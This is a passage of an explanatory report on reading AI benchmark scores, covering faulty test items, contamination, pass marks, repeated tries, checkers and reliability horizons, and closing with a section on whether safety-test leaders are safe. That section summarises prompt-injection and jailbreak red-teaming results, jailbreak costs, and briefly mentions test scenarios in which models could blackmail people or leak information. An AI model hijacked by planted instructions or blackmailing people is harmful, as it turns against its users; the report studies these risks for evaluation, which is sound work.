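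They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

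The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that failed only these would score about 84%. The best score of 80.9% was about three points below this estimated ceiling, though it looks like stagnation when compared with 100%. To tell saturation from stagnation, you need to know how many questions a competent system could pass, which a leaderboard doesn't show.

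Contamination (the presence of test material in a model's training data) pushed scores the other way. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

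OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so it might have given hints, but a second model checked the strongest cases for that. The audit shows that there was contamination, but it doesn't measure how many points each model gained from it. A lead of a few points on this benchmark could therefore reflect better programming or better recall.

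The way publishers report a score can also make a ceiling seem closer than it is. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, performance on SWE-bench Verified rose to "close to 100%" in 2025. That figure is a percentage of a human baseline, and the best raw score was no higher than 80.9%.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If no system could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%.

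### How common are faulty questions?

Published error rates for benchmark questions vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Stanford HAI reports rates of up to 42% on widely used benchmarks, with the highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which looked for suspicious questions rather than estimating a rate.

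Models that do well on the rest of a test should usually do better on each question too, and their method flagged questions that broke this pattern. One question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asked for a story about a scheming "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird scored higher than those that understood it.

Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. With 50 questions, every percentage must be even, but Stanford HAI's list includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The figures make sense as counts, since the highest, 42 out of 50, is 84%, which matches the best result Truong and colleagues report. Stanford HAI therefore appears to have printed the number of faulty questions found as the percentage of the whole benchmark that was faulty.

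*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives a better estimate for GSM8K, based on 300 randomly chosen questions.

| Figure for GSM8K | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 84% | Faulty share of the 50 most suspicious questions (Truong and colleagues) |
| about 30% | Faulty share of the first 100 questions, with 28 of the 30 faults in the grader (Truong and colleagues) |
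| 9% | Share of the 300 questions that the researchers removed or relabelled (Vendrow and colleagues) |

Vendrow and colleagues also give a figure of 5% in their text, which doesn't match the 27 out of 300 questions they list. Most of the 30% came from the grader used by a particular leaderboard, which marked "$7.00" wrong where the key had "$7". Another harness could avoid that fault, but a wrong answer in the key affects everyone who uses the benchmark.

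These faults can reorder models whose scores are close together. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards.

The share of faulty questions varies widely among other benchmarks. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) cites an estimate that 36% of the questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are faulty. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), experts had labelled 9 of 373 questions (2.4%) from the general-knowledge test MMLU as flawed. The paper's proposed automatic warning signs caught only two to four of those nine, so a search for suspicious questions can miss most of the faults.

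A tester can estimate a benchmark's ceiling by checking a random sample of its questions for flaws. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests models on British public health information, reports a manual review of 800 randomly chosen questions. The reviewers estimated that 5.5% were ambiguous or invalid, with an interval from 4.1% to 7.3%. Most of these had two acceptable answers, so a perfect model would pick the expected one about half the time and should score about 97% overall. Two models that both score 97% may therefore have no room left to improve on that test.

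### Failures that remain after cleaning

Vendrow and colleagues tested whether faulty questions explain all the remaining errors on 15 nearly solved benchmarks of arithmetic, logic, reading and other basic skills. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory.

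On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. But on most of the cleaned versions, no model scored 100%. One remaining question said that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asked what "it" referred to. Most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee. On questions about which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

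These results are from January 2025, and newer models may well answer both kinds of question correctly. The results are still good evidence that a score of about 95% can hide real and consistent failures. The researchers checked whether the benchmark was at fault for each wrong answer, so the remaining failures are hard to blame on it. Their method was weaker at finding questions where every model agreed with a wrong answer key, and missing those would make the models look better than they were.

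The cleaned GSM8K sample has 274 questions, so a model that answers them all correctly could still fail up to 1.1% of similar questions.

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a test that no longer separates the top models. That makes sense if the test is meant to rank models. Vendrow and colleagues object to the usual practice of dropping benchmarks once scores reach 90% to 95%, because developers then have little reason to fix the last few failures. They would keep using a cleaned version until models pass it completely, even if it can no longer rank them by then.

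## What score would be good enough?

The pass mark depends on what the system is for, so you can't get it from a ranking. One option is to require a perfect score on a cleaned test, but many jobs need much less, and some need more evidence than a few hundred questions can give.

*Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) uses measurement specialist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard, which is "the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose", and a passing score, which is the point on a test's scale that represents that standard. Someone therefore has to describe adequate work before picking a number. One test may also need more than one passing score. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, give the example of a university that tests applicants' English. Its English and mathematics departments may need different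 levels of fluency, and a compromise score may suit neither.

Zieky and Perie say that even perfect judges would not find a "true" pass mark, and that every pass mark ultimately depends on what people can do. A school would not require pupils to run a mile in three minutes, because a standard that no pupil can meet is useless. What is achievable matters less when choosing a tool. If a job needs a score of 99.9% and the best system scores 95%, a company can decide not to use any of the systems.

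### Borrowing a standard from people

The easiest pass mark to find is one that already exists for humans. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 27 of 30 professional exams and GPT-5.1 passed 28. The results fit a pass mark of 65%, since GPT-5.2 failed one exam with 64.1% and GPT-5.1 passed another with exactly 65%. GPT-5.2 had a slightly higher average score (79.5% to 79.4%), so the models' ranking depends on whether you count passes or average the scores.

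As with GPT-4 and the bar exam, a pass doesn't show that a model has the other skills that human candidates usually bring.

Testers can instead give the benchmark itself to people. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (Johnivan, 2025) reported a human average of 60%. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-2*, gives several other figures that could serve as the human score.

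| Human score | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | Average reported at launch |
| 62% | Successful attempts at all the test grids tried, including many that the makers later dropped |
| 66% | Successful attempts at test grids, as reported after the makers had selected the puzzles |
| 75% | Successful attempts when results are grouped by puzzle |
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved |

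A model that scored 70% would beat three of these baselines and lose to two. The best systems now score about 95%, which is above every average but below the panel's 100%.

That last figure of 100% did not require any one person to solve every puzzle. According to ARC Prize, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and a puzzle qualified only if two of them solved it within two attempts. Pooling results this way raises any group's score. In the 2020 contest on the first ARC puzzles, the best entry solved 20% of the private set, but all the entries together solved 49%. A fair comparison would therefore be between the human panel's score and the pooled score of several AI systems.

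The averages also depend on who took the test and why. ARC Prize tested 407 people from a range of occupations and paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The bonus gave them a reason to try, but also to leave a hard puzzle for an easier one. Any puzzle they viewed for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so skipping one after that lowered the average.

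*H-ARC* (2024) tested more than 1,700 online workers on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, paying each $10 plus a possible $1 bonus for solving and explaining one randomly chosen puzzle. They averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Two people who had tested the private puzzles for the benchmark's makers scored 97% and 98%. The puzzles, the people and their pay all differed, so we can't say how much each contributed to the gap, but "human level" on this benchmark could have meant either 64% or 98%.

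*ARC-AGI-3* has a better-matched comparison, because ARC Prize gave people and models the same instructions and let each person try a game only once. But the baseline doesn't represent an average person, because the median for each level covers only the people who completed it. If only four of the ten people who tried a game finish a level, the other six don't affect that level's baseline.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, would make such choices visible. Developers following it would report the number of people tested and any important differences between the human and AI tests. They would also have to justify summarising the human results with any measure other than the mean or the one used for the model.

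Even a well-documented human baseline helps only if the work of the people it measured would be adequate for the job. The average member of the public is a poor standard for a system that will check drug doses. A pharmacist is a better one, provided the pharmacist's own error rate is acceptable.

### Asking experts to imagine a borderline performer

When nobody can test suitable people, experts can estimate how such people would do. William Angoff described the best-known method in 1971. Here is how it would work for a test of drug dosing.

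1. The organisers recruit judges who know the job. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15.
2. The judges agree on a description of a borderline performer, such as a nurse whose knowledge of doses is only just good enough.
3. Each judge goes through the questions and estimates how many of 100 borderline nurses would answer each one correctly.
4. The judges compare their estimates, explain the largest differences and revise their numbers if they wish.
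5. The organisers add up each judge's probabilities to get an expected score, then average these scores across the judges.

If judge *j* gives question *i* a probability *p*ᵢⱼ, and there are *J* judges, the pass mark is

(1/*J*) Σⱼ Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ.

Cizek works through an example with 13 judges and 10 questions. The first round of estimates gave a pass mark of 72.6% and the second gave 73.8%, which means eight right answers out of ten. In the second round, the most lenient judge's estimates still averaged 63% and the strictest judge's 79%. The standard deviation of the judges' averages fell from 6.9 to 4.65 points. Cizek warns that closer agreement doesn't necessarily make the result better, since one forceful judge may have swayed the others.

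If the judges' final estimates were independent, the pass mark would have a standard error of about 1.3 points (4.65/√13). The judges' discussion makes their estimates less independent, so another panel's pass mark could easily differ by more than that.

A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education called the method "fundamentally flawed". Robert Glaser, whose 1963 article had contrasted relative and absolute standards, co-wrote it. He and his co-authors doubted that judges could form a stable picture of a borderline student and keep it in mind from question to question. Cizek replied three years later that researchers had hardly tested these claims. Zieky and Perie take a middle position and advise organisers to check the estimates against real test results and drop the method's answer if it doesn't fit.

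The method also works less well for AI systems, because their mistakes may not follow the human pattern. A borderline nurse who misses a few rare drugs will still know the common ones, so you can roughly infer what the nurse knows from a score of 74%. An AI system might get the same score by knowing the rare drugs and getting a common one wrong. To keep such a system from passing, the judges could require every acceptable system to answer certain questions correctly. Testers call this conjunctive scoring, because strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another.

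Experts could also judge real work instead of imagined performers. In the contrasting-groups method, they sort test-takers into qualified and unqualified groups, and the organisers can set the pass mark at the score where half of the test-takers are qualified. For AI, experts could inspect finished work from systems with a range of scores. Zieky and Perie recommend hiding the scores until the experts have finished, so that the scores don't influence their judgments.

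### Working from the cost of failure

Some uses allow a direct calculation. Suppose the invented benchmark consists of faulty programs representative of those a company needs to repair. The company is considering E, which came last and repairs 2% of them.

In one use, software tests every repair before anyone installs it, and for now assume that the tests never pass a bad one. A good repair saves $100 of a programmer's time, and producing and testing an attempt costs 50 cents. If *p* is the success rate, *V* the value of a success and *c* the cost of an attempt, the company gains on average when *pV* is greater than *c*. The pass mark is therefore

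*p* = *c*/*V* = 0.50/100 = 0.5%.

In the other use, the repairs go straight into a payment system without a test. A good repair again gains *G* = $100, but a bad one causes an average loss of *L* = $20,000. The company gains when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, so the pass mark is

*p* = *L*/(*G* + *L*) = 20,000/20,100 = 99.5%.

| | Software tests each repair | Repairs go straight into use |
| --- | --- | --- |
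| Pass mark | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| E's average result per attempt, at 2% | gain of $1.50 | loss of $19,598 |
| Average result for a 99% system | gain of $98.50 | loss of $101 |

All five systems in the invented ranking are good enough for the first use, but none is good enough for the second, where even a system that succeeds 99% of the time would lose the company money.

Zieky and Perie describe the same trade-off in education. A pass mark that is too low passes people who should fail, and one that is too high fails people who should pass. Passing a bad candidate is the worse mistake when the test licenses airline pilots. If passing bad candidates did no harm, a pass mark would be unnecessary. The tested repairs are close to this case, because a failed attempt costs only 50 cents.

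A human reviewer would put the company between these extremes. Suppose the reviewer charges $20 per repair and catches 90% of the bad ones. The expected loss from bad repairs falls to a tenth of what it was, and the pass mark drops from 99.5% to about 96%. The 99% system would now earn the company $59 per repair, but it would lose $21 per repair if the reviewer caught only half of the bad ones.

The figures are invented, and a real company may know its losses only roughly. But a rough estimate is often enough, because *L* affects the result so strongly. If a bad repair cost $2,000 instead of $20,000, the pass mark without a check would still be 95%. The calculation is unsuitable for harms that nobody will put a price on, which need a separate limit.

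### What a hundred tries are worth

A weak system can also try the same problem repeatedly. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For E, with *p* = 0.02 and 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The tries would cost the company at most $50, and about $22 on average if it stopped at the first success.

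Real tries are less independent than this. Models often repeat their mistakes, as they did on the Olympiad problems, and a misleading bug report stays misleading however often the model reads it. The usual measure, pass@k, handles this by giving every problem *x* its own success rate. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines it as the average over problems of

1 − (1 − *p*(*x*))ᵏ.

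Each extra try adds less than the one before, so for a given average success rate, this figure is highest when all problems are equally hard for the system. Putting a benchmark's average score into the simple formula therefore gives the most optimistic answer. The table shows four ways E could average 2%.

| E's chance of success on a single try | Problems solved at least once in 100 tries |
| --- | --- |
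| 2% on every problem | 87% |
| 4% on half of the problems, 0% on the rest | 49% |
| 20% on a tenth of the problems, 0% on the rest | 10% |
| 100% on a fiftieth of the problems, 0% on the rest | 2% |

Repeated tests suggest that current systems are far from the first row. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports three attempts by GPT-6 Astra at each of 29 game-development tasks. Astra solved 11 tasks on the first attempt, 18 in at least one attempt, and ten in all three. If each attempt had independently had an 11 in 29 chance on every task, we would expect Astra to have solved about 22 tasks at least once and only one or two in all three attempts.

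GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on each run, it would have solved 98% of the tasks at least once, but it solved only about two thirds.

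The system that scores best with one try per problem may not be the best choice when it gets a hundred. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* warns that training can raise a model's success rate on the first try while reducing the number of problems it solves over many tries. A company that plans to use many tries should test systems with many tries, ideally as many as its budget allows.

### How good the checker has to be

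Repeated tries are useful only if someone can recognise the successful one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) distinguishes tasks with an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, from tasks without one. Solving a problem once in 100 tries counts as solving it if the check is reliable. When there is no reliable check, the share of problems a system solves at least once is only an upper limit on the share it will get right in practice.

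*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) shows how much more often a system can produce a right answer than choose it. On a set of hard problems, doubling the number of tries from 8 to 16 raised the share with at least one right answer from 60.3% to 68.9%. The share on which the researchers' trained method chose a right answer barely changed, from 37.9% to 38.0%.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions majority voting as an option when nobody can verify the answers. Voting would rarely help E, which might produce two right answers in 100 tries, because the right answer could win only if no wrong answer appeared as often.

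An imperfect check can make mistakes in two directions. If it rejects a good answer, the company pays for more tries. If it accepts a bad one, the company may install it. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that the check accepts, and suppose that it accepts every right one. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

| Wrong answers that the check accepts | Share of E's accepted answers that are right |
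| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% |

If the check accepts 1 in 100 bad repairs, a third of E's accepted repairs would be bad, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for a system that is right 99% of the time. A weak system therefore needs a much better checker. For 99.5% of E's accepted repairs to be right, as the payment system requires, the check could accept only about 1 in every 10,000 bad repairs. A formal proof checker may be that reliable, but many software test suites are not.

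### How reliability changes a claim

Developers often describe what a system can do without saying how reliably it does it. METR's main measure includes reliability. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. METR estimates both by fitting a curve to the model's results on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

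Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. It could be described as able to do two days' work or a morning's work, depending on whether someone can tolerate failure half the time or a fifth of the time.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, but its type of curve gives a rough idea. With a 50% horizon *h*, the predicted success rate on a task of length *t* is

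1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Taking 16 hours and 3 hours as exact gives *b* = 0.83, which leads to these values:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | about 70 minutes |
| 95% | about 27 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The lower rows only illustrate how steeply the claim shrinks, and METR gives good reasons for not reporting them as results. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

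The top row is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even after METR enlarged the set, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon were still 3 hours, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would be less than a minute.

To estimate these hours, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, asked them to work quickly, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The professionals were new to each project, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take someone who already knew it. The tasks also had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A company therefore shouldn't assume that an agent with a 3-hour horizon can do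 tasks that take its own staff three hours.

### Leaving a margin

The strongest practical objection to a fixed pass mark is that the same system's score changes with the prompt, the harness and the choice of questions, so a system could pass or fail because of how someone ran the test. Rankings are often steadier, as the ImageNet remake showed for widely separated models.

The usual reply is to leave a margin. Zieky and Perie note that policymakers may move a pass mark to reduce the risk that someone passes or fails by luck. For a dangerous job, they would raise it. Suppose a job needs a true success rate above 90%. If testers wanted at most a 5% chance of passing a system whose true rate is only 90%, they would have to require 462 correct answers on a 500-question test, or 92.4%.

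That margin allows for luck, but not for a change of questions. According to the line fitted to the ImageNet results, a model needed about 81% on the old pictures to reach 70% on the new ones, so a safe margin there would have been about 11 points. Testers can estimate the margin for their own use by writing a second set of questions from recent work and comparing scores on the two sets.

No reasonable margin can cover every change of harness. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by outside researchers. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. A pass mark should apply to a model together with a named harness, and a company that changes either one should repeat the test. The margin then only has to cover the remaining variation.

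The size of the test matters most for very high pass marks. To show that a system's true rate is above 99.5%, with the same 5% risk of error, testers would need 598 right answers in a row, so even 500 out of 500 on the invented benchmark would not be enough. Showing that a system's true rate is above the 0.5% pass mark for tested repairs would take only six right answers out of 500, and E, in last place, has ten.

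## Does the best score on a safety test show that a system is safe?

Suppose that the leader on a safety test fails in 0.05% of trials and its closest rival in 1%. With enough trials, luck can't explain a gap that wide, and it is tempting to call the leader safe. That conclusion needs four more claims to be true:

- The testers pushed the system as hard as people will push it in use.
- The remaining failures do an acceptable amount of harm, given how many there will be and how bad each one is.
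- The system has a low failure rate because it behaves safely, and not because it is too weak to do what the test forbids.
- If the leader is also more capable than its rivals, its better behaviour makes up for the greater damage it could do.

### How hard did the testers push?

An AI agent that reads emails and web pages may come across a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted there to turn the agent against its user. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) compares human and AI attackers on the same set of prompt injection scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Human testers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models, succeeded in 84%, although its training hadn't included these scenarios.

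GPT-5.1 was the same model both times, so a failure rate depends on the attacker as well as the system. If GPT-Red defeated another model in 40% of the scenarios, comparing that figure with the human testers' 13% against GPT-5.1 would make the other model look three times worse, though it would be much harder to defeat. GPT-Red may have done better partly because software can keep trying long after a person would stop.

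GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released later, did far better against the same attacker. It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. But OpenAI had trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, so although the test scenarios were new to Sol, the figure is a poor guide to how it would do against an attacker that uses different methods. OpenAI also reports that its newer attackers keep finding threats that can break existing models.

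OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial remedy. It reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to draw out help that a model should refuse. An attacker that played no part in Astra's training wrote half of them. The comparison with older models is still biased in Astra's favor, because OpenAI's attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models are in the same position as the filter models on Humanity's Last Exam, so Astra's lead over them probably overstates the improvement.

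The research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four companies' models under identical conditions. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these counts:

| Model | Found with 1,000 random attacks | Found with 500 expert-guided attacks |
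| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance raised the yield per attack about twelvefold on Grok and twenty-sixfold on Gemini. It made no difference against the two leaders, which is good evidence that their safeguards are stronger. None of the 1,500 attacks worked on either leader, which puts the statistical upper bound on the success rate of similar attacks at about 0.2%. However, all of these attacks combined techniques that were already public, and FAR.AI warns that meeting its standard doesn't make a model secure.

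FAR.AI also reported the cost of the search. Finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while spending more than $14,200 found none for the other two. Unlike a rank, these costs can be compared with what an attacker might spend. The failed searches are stronger evidence that a casual attacker would fail than that a government would.

Older British results show that safeguards can improve greatly without making a system secure. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next. The time needed rose roughly 40-fold, but the testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried.

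Changing the style of attack can also change which system comes first. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested a group of commercial models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once also grows with the number of attempts. If a system has a 0.05% failure rate, an attacker who gets 1,000 independent attempts has a 39% chance. For its tests with longer conversations, OpenAI therefore counts Astra as successful only if it withstands all *n* attempts, and shows how the result changes as *n* grows. Ulurmak and Kurban found no shared protocol that developers apply across leading models, so two companies' failure rates may come from tests with different attackers, budgets and graders.

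### How many failures will there be, and how bad?

Harm depends on the number of failures, which the rate alone doesn't give. Call every occasion on which a system meets the kind of situation in the test an exposure. The expected number of failures is then

exposures × failure rate.

If the leading system fails 0.05% of the time, it will fail 50,000 times in 100 million exposures. That is 20 times better than a rival with a 1% failure rate, which would fail a million times. The 50,000 failures might be tolerable if each one is a rude reply, but they would be a disaster if each one sends a customer's bank details to a thief.

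Sol's 0.05% failure rate is against a strong attacker. Most conversations contain no attack, so testers should count only attacks of that quality as exposures when they estimate failures. If one conversation in 10,000 contained such an attack, 100 million conversations would include 10,000 attacks and produce about five failures.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a correction of this kind for tests in which a model should refuse harmful requests. They multiply the share of requests that the model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

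calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and take the prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column shows the result of their formula for 100 million queries.

| Category | Requests not refused | Share of real queries | Failures per 100 million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
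| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1,100 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | about 6,900 |

The failure rates differ by a factor of about two, but the expected numbers of failures differ by a factor of about six. The formula assumes that the benchmark's requests are typical of real ones in the same category, but developers often choose harder ones on purpose. OpenAI built one of its main safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Multiplying those rates by prevalence would overestimate the number of failures.

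An overall rate also depends on the mix of uses. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports clinicians' ratings of answers from 13 language models. It counts an answer as dangerous if a clinician marked it as a meaningful failure for either harmlessness or accuracy. The share of dangerous answers was close to zero in general surgery and endocrinology, 38.2% in pathology, and 89.9% for questions that required reading an electrocardiogram, the trace of a patient's heartbeat. A cardiology ward and a surgical ward could get very different results from the same model, and neither could predict its own results from the model's average.

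An accurate count of failures can still rank the less safe of two systems higher if the failures differ in severity. Suppose two systems each have 100 million exposures, a minor failure costs $1, and a serious one costs $10,000.

| | Leader | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Failures | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Share that are serious | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Serious failures | 5,000 | 500 |
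| Total cost | about $50 million | about $5.5 million |

The leader fails a tenth as often but does about nine times as much harm. Most safety benchmarks couldn't show this. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 use pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with prior research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The review also found that 170 test only risks their makers specified beforehand, so a model can lead on them and still fail in ways nobody thought to test.

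ShellBench, a test of everyday personal tasks, illustrates how varied the failures can be. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report from November 2026, agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. In one task, they overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they failed to hide a confidential token for a bank upload in 18.6% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, but it succeeded in all three identical runs of a task less than half of the time.

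About 10% of the ShellBench attempts with a broadly correct result also broke a safety requirement. A test that checks only the result would count those attempts as successes.

### Is a low rate a sign of safe behaviour?

OpenAI points out that a model can look safer by becoming less capable or by refusing more requests. For example, the grader for AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, averages the share of each task's criteria that an agent meets and subtracts the result from 1. It also records whether the agent refused, but doesn't count this in the score. An agent that agrees to help and then fails at the task therefore gets the same credit as one that refuses.

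Wang and colleagues, whose audit of agent-safety benchmarks also revealed the R-Judge baseline, tested 18 models on three of the benchmarks. The table shows the three models that each came first on one benchmark. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection.

| Model | R-Judge, balanced accuracy | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 (1st) | 0.76 (12th) | 0.61 (8th) |
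| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.59 (15th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 (17th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |

A developer who looked only at AgentHarm would pick Llama-3.1-8B, which came second to last on the other two tests. It is a small model that scored 30.4% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gets 25%. Some of its AgentHarm score may therefore come from being unable to finish harmful tasks, though it's impossible to tell from the score how much.

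The benchmarks test different behaviours, so Wang and colleagues don't treat their conflicting results as proof that any of them is faulty. They also found some support for AgentHarm. Across 19 models, its scores correlated at 0.72 with those from a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for general knowledge, though the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). AgentHarm seems to measure willingness to comply with harmful requests, but a developer can't use it as a general measure of safety.

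A model that refuses more harmful tasks than its predecessor can still get a worse safety score if it is also more capable. Suppose that one version attempts 40% of harmful tasks and completes 30% of those, or 12% of the total. The next version attempts only 20% but completes 90% of those, or 18% of the total, which is a worse score. Testers can separate changes in refusal from changes in capability by reporting refusals and by giving both versions harmless tasks of the same difficulty.

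Capability can also raise a safety score. On R-Judge, where a model has to spot unsafe records, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between balanced accuracy and scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores. This is probably because balanced accuracy depends on recognising danger, which takes knowledge.

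The test can still be useful. If a company wants a model to review other agents' work for risks, a more knowledgeable reviewer may be better. But if scores rise simply because models know more, the rise is not evidence that their developers have made them behave better. Ren and colleagues made this argument in 2024 in *Safetywashing*. In Wang and colleagues' summary of that paper, apparent progress on safety can be entangled with general capability.

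More knowledgeable models tended to do worse on another safety measure. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, the correlation between general knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models. Whether the most capable model looks safest therefore depends on the test.

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and each was run once on each test. Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can easily mislead. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. In a quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction.

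Expert preference isn't a reliable substitute for a safety test either. In the study of clinical answers, at least 736 clinicians compared pairs of answers 26,804 times without knowing which model had written them. They most often preferred GPT-OSS-120B, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings indicated a clinically meaningful failure, the highest rate among the 12 models listed in the results. Llama 3.3 70B came second to last in preference but had the second-lowest failure rate, 6.8%.

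Elhassan and colleagues warn against using these rates as a safety ranking, because the models didn't all face the same cases. Clinicians also didn't consistently prefer dangerous models. The second most preferred model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a fairly low rate of 7.2%, while GPT-4o, the least preferred, had a high rate of 15.7%.

In each individual comparison, both answers respond to the same case, so differences between cases don't affect the result. In a substantial share of these comparisons, the preferred answer scored no better on safety than the other answer. Length, clarity and completeness explained the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. A clinician may well prefer a full, clear answer even if it contains one dangerous sentence.

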